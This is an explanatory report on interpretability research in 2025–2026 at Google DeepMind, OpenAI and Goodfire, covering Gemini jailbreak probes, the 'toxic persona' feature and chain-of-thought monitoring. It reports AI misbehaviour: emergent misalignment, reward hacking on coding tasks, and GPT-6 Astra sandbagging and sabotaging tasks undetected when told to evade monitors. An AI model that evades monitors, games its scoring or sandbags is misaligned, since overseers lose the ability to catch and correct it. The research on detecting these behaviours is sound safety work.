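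Researchers can also use a proxy task at the end of a project to check what they think they have discovered. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, working under the team's supervision, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider its work, and that the extra training had largely taught it when to do so.

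To test this, the team built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model only decided when to steer it into reconsidering. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The team prefers this kind of test to a claim that a feature "looks like" it represents reconsidering, because the hybrid could have failed.

### The objection from fundamental science

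The most serious criticism was that demanding early usefulness would steer researchers away from important discoveries. A commenter on the LessWrong post, whom others address as Richard, argued that it is almost impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will be useful. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years.

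*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a similar case with a story about glass. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, told it at a workshop in response to the team's post. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, were producing spectacles that let people with poor sight keep working. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because it could reveal ships long before the naked eye could see them. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky instead of the sea and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, because people can take this second kind of intelligence apart and inspect every calculation.

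A reader called Davi replied that Galileo had not acted on a whim, because he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the post. The corrected story supports both sides, since Galileo's instrument came from practical work on spectacles and spyglasses, but a demand for practical results within two weeks would have limited its use to watching the harbour.

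Nanda, Smith and colleagues had anticipated this objection and said it might be right. They disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research the field should do, though they wanted some of it to continue. They believed that curiosity-driven work was already over-represented because researchers enjoy it most, so the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards practical problems. They also said that their two-week limit on open-ended exploration was a time to check in, and that researchers could continue if they had new ideas or signs of progress.

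This answer depends on how researchers already spend their time, which the team admitted was hard to judge. The team had the impression that most of the field favoured curiosity-driven basic science, but was less sure how many people were attempting full reverse-engineering. If very few were, the argument for moving people away from it would be much weaker.

The team also described a successful exception to its own advice. Lindsey's group at Anthropic found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One project began with the vague question of what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, really is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. They could then test whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team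 thought the researchers might have made no progress if they had insisted on a task from the start. It attributed the group's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### Is partial understanding enough?

In an exchange with Richard, another commenter, Rohin, argued that most progress comes from modest steps, and that methods such as monitoring the chain of thought could be what prevents a catastrophe. He accepted that nobody might know in advance that they would work. Richard wanted research that could provide that knowledge, because otherwise people would be relying on luck, but he didn't claim that everyone would die without a complete theory of intelligence.

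Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding on similar grounds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal opinion. He compared practical methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but someone who doesn't know why it worked won't know when it is about to fail. He wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI, which may differ greatly from today's.

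Gao also argued that ambitious research can measure its progress. Researchers can replace part of a model's activity with what their explanation predicts, then see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually make them harder. A commenter replied that humans probably can't fully understand a model, because answering even one question about it with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere that could change the answer. Gao conceded that the goal might be unattainable but thought the potential benefit justified the attempt.

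Another reader raised the problem behind Amodei's footnote 8, that correcting a model with an interpretability tool can train it to evade the tool. The reader thought a deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would help developers correct the cause of a problem instead of suppressing the signal. That possibility is the best reason to keep funding ambitious work alongside the team's programme, although nobody has shown that a deeper method would resist evasion.

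*Balancing rigor and utility* warns that proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. Nanda, Smith and colleagues themselves gave the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and fail against a strategic liar. They advised researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when they find one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues, more pessimistically, that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores end up prioritizing the scores.

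Future models may also differ from the proxies used to study them. One way to extract a secret from a current model is to write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. A commenter expected this to stop working as models learned to recognise the trick, and proposed testing it on models that researchers had taught about it. A member of the team replied that such models were useful for testing a specific prediction, but that discoveries made by exploring them might not apply to real models. Neither kind of test covers dangers that no current model shows and that nobody has thought to build into an artificial one.

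### Gemma Scope 2

Less than three weeks after explaining why it had moved away from SAEs, the team released a large collection of them. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025), describes tools for every size of Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. To make the tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total. It believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab.

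The collection covers ten models, with a basic version and a chat version at each of five sizes. It includes transcoders as well as SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the activity it receives, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. Transcoders are useful for tracing circuits because they show how one set of features leads to another. Cross-layer transcoders, which follow a computation through several layers, are available only for the two smallest sizes.

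In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a shorter post for researchers, the team repeated that basic research on SAEs was no longer a priority but said it hoped the tools would help others. That fits the March 2025 results, in which SAEs had been more useful for finding unexpected things than for detecting known ones. University researchers who couldn't afford to train hundreds of SAEs can now download them.

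Gemma Scope 2 is the closest Google DeepMind has come to what Amodei wanted from companies, since it makes interpretability research easier for people outside the large laboratories. However, the tools work only on Gemma 3, so outsiders can't use them to inspect the Gemini models, which are Google's most powerful.

### Probes in Gemini

The team's best-documented work of 2026 builds directly on probes, the simpler method that outperformed the SAEs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and faster Gemini model, and report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

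The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Using a second language model to check every prompt for danger might double the cost of running the service. A probe uses numbers that Gemini has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors in the study.

Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A basic linear probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token request for an attack. If the tokens in the request score 10 and all the others score −1, the average is −0.999, while a harmless prompt would average −1. Using only the highest-scoring tokens would avoid this dilution, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will score highly by chance. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest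 of those averages, which would be 10 in this example.

The table gives error rates for several of the methods compared. The known jailbreaks were publicly available tricks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by turning each request into a story.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
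| One probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Chosen probe, best run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe handled long prompts despite being trained only on short ones. Another kind of probe worked about as well when trained on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

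Kramár and colleagues found that combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors overall than using either alone, although the uncertainty in the estimates was large. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which AI models write and improve programs, to search for new probe designs. It found one that performed about as well as the best human design, a small example of the automated research that Nanda thought might eventually change interpretability's prospects.

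The results partly support Amodei's hope that seeing inside models would help developers block jailbreaks systematically. The chosen probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but it missed more than 40% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The probes are also much narrower than an "MRI for AI". They look for one kind of user request, which the researchers had to define and illustrate with examples. They aren't designed to show whether Gemini itself is deceptive or seeks power. To find problems in the model itself, the team has relied partly on reading what it writes. Before the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the team looked through transcripts from the model's training and found some awareness of tests, along with odd expressions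 of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". The company briefly discussed this work in its safety report on the model.

### People and money

The public record shows what the DeepMind team chose to work on, but not whether the company gave it more staff or a larger budget after April 2025, as Amodei had asked. Gemma Scope 2 must have required a lot of computing power and storage, which shows that the company was willing to pay for one big project. Without figures for earlier years, it is unclear whether spending rose.

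*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability across all organisations. This doesn't settle the question either, because it is a single estimate for one year and doesn't separate Google DeepMind's staff from everyone else's.

There is much better evidence that the team changed direction, but the timing makes it unlikely that Amodei caused the change. The team had published its case against prioritising SAEs a month before his essay, and it attributed its wider change of strategy to disappointing results and more capable models. It did call for more researchers to join its kind of work, but it encouraged them to move away from the detailed reverse-engineering that had made Amodei optimistic.

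## OpenAI's response

Amodei named OpenAI and Google DeepMind when he urged rivals to put more resources into interpretability. During 2025, OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to explain why some models turn malicious, and they trained simpler networks to make full reverse-engineering easier. But the company relied mainly on reading its models' written reasoning, and in September 2026 it reported that this method was becoming less reliable.

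OpenAI had published interpretability research before Amodei's call. In May 2023, it used GPT-4 to describe the concepts that individual neurons respond to in GPT-2, a much older model, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In June 2024, its researchers published a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features. Willison noted that two of the nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the past month.

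No OpenAI executive is known to have replied publicly to Amodei's essay. *An Alien Mind*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), covers some of the same ground without mentioning Amodei. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", almost the phrase that Amodei took from Chris Olah. But he is gloomier than Amodei, concluding that researchers can discover "little mechanisms" inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but can't describe the behaviour of the whole in a way that people can fully understand.

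### The "toxic persona" feature

Early in 2025, Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow harmful task could make its behaviour harmful more generally. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write code with security holes, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

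On 18 June 2025, eight weeks after Amodei's essay, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, in which they looked inside the model for the cause of this misalignment. They first showed that the effect was not specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and used another model to count the answers that were malicious, illegal or unethical. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to make money, and the copy trained on bad car advice begins its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi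 scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 questions and selected 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
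3. They read the passages of text that activated those ten features most strongly.

The most powerful of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others related to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, and that fine-tuning it on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice and also do other bad things.

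Monitoring the toxic persona feature could also have alerted an auditor to a problem before the 44-question misalignment test did. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% (300) of the 6,000 training examples were bad, but the model still scored 0% on the test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad.

This is some of the better evidence for Amodei's claim that examining a model's internals can reveal a problem that tests of behaviour miss. However, the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied openly misaligned models. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that brought out the bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, so an auditor might have recognised them by reading descriptions of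 all 100. Wang and colleagues didn't know whether anyone could then work out which features mattered without a known misbehaviour to test them against.

Black-box methods also did well on the same problem. When the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, to give bad answers, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it had a "bad boy persona". Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment, and this didn't require interpretability either.

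Wang and colleagues said the study made them more optimistic about SAEs, which had helped them progress faster than simpler representation engineering. Google DeepMind's team had reached a less favourable view three months earlier, but the two groups had used SAEs for different tasks. The DeepMind researchers knew they were looking for harmful requests and could train a probe on examples, whereas the OpenAI researchers were looking for a cause they couldn't name in advance and used an SAE to list candidates.

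### From two models to one

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning works only if the auditor has a healthy version for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed that requirement by comparing a bad answer and a good answer from the same model to the same prompt. For each feature they estimated how much it had contributed to an answer:

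effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

*d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the model's activity on the prompt and *ā* is the average over many prompts. The gradient *g* measures how the model's error on that answer changes as the activity changes. The first part of the formula is large if a push along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely. The second part is large if the feature is more active than usual. A feature gets a high score only if both are true. Subtracting the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one shows which features made the difference. The formula is an approximation, but it avoids running the model separately for each of two million features.

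Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The second fault is similar to the flattery that Potts cited as a problem interpretability had failed to catch. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responded to angry political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. Nobody had predicted that the two faults would share a cause. The researchers still had to know which answers were bad before they could use the method.

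In another follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour looked at features that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most was normally active at the start of every chatbot reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. The training had apparently weakened the model's usual character and strengthened a worse one.

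### Training a network with few connections

SAEs try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues asked whether they could train a less tangled network from the start. Leo Gao is the OpenAI researcher who defended the goal of full understanding when Google DeepMind's team was giving it up. He and his co-authors objected that methods such as Anthropic's circuit tracing explain a model through features that researchers only partly understand, so the resulting circuit may reflect the method as well as the model.

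OpenAI researchers trained small language models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections, but OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports only a few dozen per neuron in the sparse models. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so the limit makes a model more likely to learn each concept in one place.

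The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a line of code. To find the smallest circuit that could do each task, they used a pruning program that switched off as many parts of the model as possible, fixing each at its average activity, while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models equally good at predicting Python. The circuits could do the tasks with everything else switched off, and switching off only the circuit badly damaged the full model's performance.

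One task was to close a piece of text with the right quotation mark. In Python, text that opens with a double quote must end with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron in that layer gives a positive number for a double quote and a negative number for a single quote.
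3. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote. It copies the second neuron's number from there to the end of the text.
4. If the copied number is positive, the model writes a double quote. If it is negative, the model writes a single quote.

The full diagram has 12 parts and nine connections. A person can check every step, which was not possible with the Dallas circuit because Anthropic's method left the attention patterns unexplained.

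A good explanation of a circuit should also predict mistakes, and the explanation of a second circuit did. This circuit decides whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Suppose a simple list has one opening bracket in ten words and symbols, and a nested list has two in ten. The averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 tells them apart. But two opening brackets in 40 words and symbols average only 0.05, so the circuit mistakes a long nested list for a simple one. The researchers predicted that the full model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. They also got it to add an extra closing bracket by putting a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment.

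This meets the standard that testingthewaters later proposed for Goodfire's work, that you should learn more about a model's behaviour from an explanation than from the prompt. Still, the researchers chose the three circuits by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much messier than the quotation one. Its main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task.

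### Why the method doesn't reach the largest models

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect better techniques to narrow this gap but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that developers won't be able to use the method to train the most advanced models or to explain existing ones fully.

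OpenAI's researchers suggest two ways around this problem. They could train an understandable model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. Or they could train a sparse model to imitate an existing model on one important subject, such as deception, using "bridges" to translate activity between the two. In an early test on a four-layer model, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote where a double one belonged. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

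The main obstacle remained a year later. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, reports that researchers still struggle to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The small circuits may also misrepresent the full model. Pruning fixes parts at their average activity, which can change how the rest of the network works, so a pruned circuit might do a task differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't fully rule this out. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a more favourable study, cites a critique of such circuits with the phrase "may be interpretable yet unfaithful" in its title.

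### Keeping the chain of thought readable

OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations, in Pachocki's words, has been to monitor their chain of thought. It made this bet before Amodei wrote his essay. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, in which they used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of o3-mini, a more capable model, for signs that it was exploiting flaws in how its programming tasks were scored. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and answers. Pachocki and Gao both co-wrote the paper, so some of the same people worked on monitoring models' outputs and interpreting their internals.

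OpenAI calls this a kind of interpretability, but it is a black-box method. Its main advantage is that it works on the largest models today, and on plans thousands of words long.

The method depends on a rule much like the one in Amodei's footnote 8. Pachocki explains that OpenAI trains its models on the results of their reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

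OpenAI's staff have said openly that this safeguard may not last. In July 2025, Pachocki and OpenAI's Mark Chen joined Nanda, Hendrycks and researchers from Anthropic in signing a paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which describes it in the subtitle as a "new and fragile opportunity". In a talk that November, Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, by then at OpenAI, gave two reasons why the method works. The design of current models forces them to write out their reasoning on hard problems, and they find it difficult to leave things out even when told to. He also listed four things that could end this:

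- models might drift from readable English into a private shorthand;
- developers might train directly on the reasoning;
- training on other things, such as final answers, might change the reasoning indirectly;
- new designs might let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

In its announcement of the sparse-circuits work the same month, OpenAI called full reliance on the chain of thought "a brittle strategy" and offered mechanistic interpretability as a slower but potentially more complete alternative. In December the company published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced tests of how monitorability changes with longer reasoning and more training.

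### GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported results from those tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. The model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

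OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. In its launch post, OpenAI attributes the drop to Astra's greater control over its writing on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require, so the danger is greatest for harmful acts that take little reasoning, such as choosing a wrong answer on purpose.

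OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depend partly on what the model writes, lower monitorability makes them harder to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80, while Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitor is equally good at catching Astra, Astra misbehaved 50 times. If it catches only half of Astra's misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved 80 times. Much of the improvement is probably real, because the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring, and other tests also found Astra better at staying within its limits. But the size of the improvement is less certain than the flag counts suggest.

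OpenAI concluded that the results "underscore the importance" of auditing methods that don't rely only on a model's chain of thought. This conclusion brings OpenAI closer to Amodei's position. Anthropic has reported a similar trend in Claude Mythos 5.2.

The decline increases the need for internal methods but does not improve them. These methods may help fill the gap that Astra has opened, because circuit tracing has worked best on short computations, such as the step from Dallas to Austin, while written reasoning is still most informative on long ones. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI can use internal readings to catch the evasions that its chain-of-thought monitors missed.

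Pachocki wants to train monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring. His plan doesn't require reverse-engineering the model, and in that respect it resembles Google's probes more than Gao's circuits. OpenAI would also have to keep the new monitors' readings out of the model's training, as it tries to do with the chain of thought.

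### Did OpenAI invest more?

OpenAI's published work on interpretability increased in 2025. Between June and December, OpenAI published the persona study, two follow-ups and the sparse-circuits paper, and released the sparse models and the code for viewing their circuits. TechCrunch's *OpenAI found features in AI models that correspond to different ‘personas’* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "investing more" in interpretability. Dan Mossing led OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team, according to an MIT Technology Review article that mishka_discord (2025) quotes. There are no known public figures for the team's size, budget or share of OpenAI's computing power, before or after April 2025.

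Less evidence is available of OpenAI's interpretability work in 2026. The persona study appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, but the project was already a year old. OpenAI's best-documented safety research that year concerned models' behaviour and written reasoning. Pachocki's interest in internal monitors and the company's talks with the start-up Goodfire suggest that OpenAI is still interested in interpretability, though neither shows how much it spends on it.

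None of this work has a visible link to Amodei's appeal. TechCrunch reports that Evans's study inspired the persona research, and OpenAI's work on the chain of thought predates the appeal. The sparse-circuits project continued Gao's earlier research on SAEs and also drew on Anthropic's work. Gao and colleagues discuss circuit tracing as a method to improve on, and they thank Anthropic's Olah, Batson and Lindsey for discussions and feedback.

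## Start-ups, universities and public funders

Amodei gave his competitors a commercial reason to invest in interpretability as well as a safety one. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn it into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations for decisions highly, and that competitors who didn't want that to happen should invest more themselves.

His example is mortgage lending, where he calls the opacity of current models a "legal blocker" because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the main reasons. A bank could ask a language model to explain a refusal, but the answer might describe a calculation the model never did, as Claude's did when it was asked how it had added 36 and 59. An interpretability tool might be able to show that the refusal was based on the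 applicant's debts and not their neighbourhood.

A tool for explaining a language model's lending decisions would be hard to sell. Lenders already have scoring formulas that add points for income and subtract them for debt, so they can see which item lowered an applicant's score the most. A language model would have to make much better decisions than the formula to be worth the trouble of explaining it. The explanations would also have to work nearly every time, because a bank has to give reasons to everyone it turns down. Circuit tracing worked well on only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried.

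VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, published two months after the essay, made the business case with hypothetical customers, such as a bank that must explain a refused loan and a manufacturer that wants to know why an AI suggested a particular supplier. It also quoted the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, who said that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Kapoor warned against assuming that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they understand its internals. Many effective safeguards, such as filtering a model's answers, don't require that understanding. His objection is stronger for safety than for lending, because a bank with a very reliable model still owes a rejected applicant an explanation.

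There was no clear public sign by December 2026 that Anthropic had sold explanations of this kind. Its best-documented uses of interpretability were in its own safety work, such as auditing models before release. The commercial argument is also in tension with Amodei's call elsewhere in the essay for an effort that "spans the whole scientific community", because a company that earned money from a better method would have a reason to keep it secret.

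### Goodfire's funding and products

Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, is a better test of demand because interpretability is its main business. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025), the company had launched less than a year earlier and had raised an initial $7 million six months before. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the $50 million round, which Menlo Ventures led.

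Goodfire announced the round on 17 April 2025, a week before Amodei published his essay. The company's early growth therefore can't have been a response to his appeal, although the essay may have helped it later. Amodei was probably referring to this deal when he wrote that Anthropic was "also investing in interpretability startups". Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and co-founder, commented on a draft of the essay.

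The money was partly for Ember, a platform Goodfire introduced in December 2024. Ember identifies the concepts a model has learned and lets users adjust how active they are. VentureBeat describes a demonstration in which users painted concepts onto a canvas and an image model generated a matching picture.

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published that July, chief executive Eric Ho agreed with Amodei that there was a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He hoped interpretability tools would help developers debug and edit models as well as audit them. His main example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was "off" before the release but couldn't say exactly what. Ho argued that better tools might have let them trace that impression to a specific change inside the model.

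Ho also expected interpretability to help scientists extract new knowledge from models. Goodfire had already studied Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation, and its researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's internal activity. Goodfire then announced a partnership in materials science in July 2025 and another in genomic medicine in September.

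These partnerships suggest that there was some demand, though the announcements don't show how much anyone paid. The demand was closer to what Amodei describes in a different passage of the essay, where he observes that AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists much insight. Science may be an easier market than lending, where a rejected mortgage applicant needs the right explanation the first time. A biologist can test a surprising explanation in a laboratory and discard it if it is wrong, so an interpretability tool can be useful even if it often fails.

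In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). B Capital led the round, and other investors included Salesforce's venture arm and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts the company's total funding at $209 million. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the round's investors, but its list ends with "and others", so it is unclear whether Anthropic took part.

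*AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (Venture Capital Access Online, 2026) reproduces a press release whose headline describes Goodfire's purpose as designing models with interpretability. If this means training a model on the same interpretability readings that are supposed to test it, it could undermine the independent check Amodei described in footnote 8. Customers are likely to pay more for a repaired model than for a diagnosis of its faults, so the market may reward the practice Amodei advised developers to be very hesitant about.

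### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's valuation in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

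The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that the talks covered either an acquisition or a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers in the field had believed.

OpenAI and Goodfire went ahead with the partnership but apparently not the acquisition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because Goodfire thought it could be more valuable another way. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from inside the company.

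Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the models' internals. The researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the primary audience for the findings and will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. He thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability.

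Apollo's arrangement is closer to an outside audit. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are simply unfavourable. Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme as a whole appears much more restrictive. Goodfire is also limited as an independent check because its main job is to help the company it is examining.

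The talks are the best evidence so far that one of Anthropic's rivals was willing to spend billions of dollars on interpretability. Amodei thought competitors might invest to avoid losing customers who needed explanations, but The Information links OpenAI's interest to breaches that its own staff were struggling to understand, so the talks don't show that his commercial argument worked. OpenAI's reported motive is closer to his safety argument, though the incidents probably did more to persuade the company than his essay did.

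An acquisition might also have done less for the field than one would expect from its price. It would have moved the team to a new employer, and OpenAI could have stopped the team from working with other developers. Under the partnership, Goodfire can keep its other customers and, if its contracts allow, take methods from one company to another.

### Other AI developers

Developers that Amodei doesn't name have also done relevant work, though none of it has a visible connection to his essay. Thoughtful Technologist's newsletter *Yesterday's AI* (2025) listed Meta alongside Anthropic among the companies with notable new interpretability research at the start of November 2025. In an October paper, Meta researchers had traced circuits in one of the company's Llama models and used them to predict which steps in its reasoning were wrong. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner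 that looks for hidden triggers in open models, partly by searching for unusual attention patterns. Chinese developers have contributed a great deal by releasing their models' weights. Cammarata's neuron audits, for instance, used Alibaba's Qwen because anyone can download it and inspect every weight.

### Why interpretability might suit universities

Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need huge amounts of computing power. The toy networks that demonstrated superposition, for example, had only a handful of neurons. He particularly encourages neuroscientists to consider the field, since data is much easier to collect from an artificial network than from a brain, and some findings may apply to brains too.

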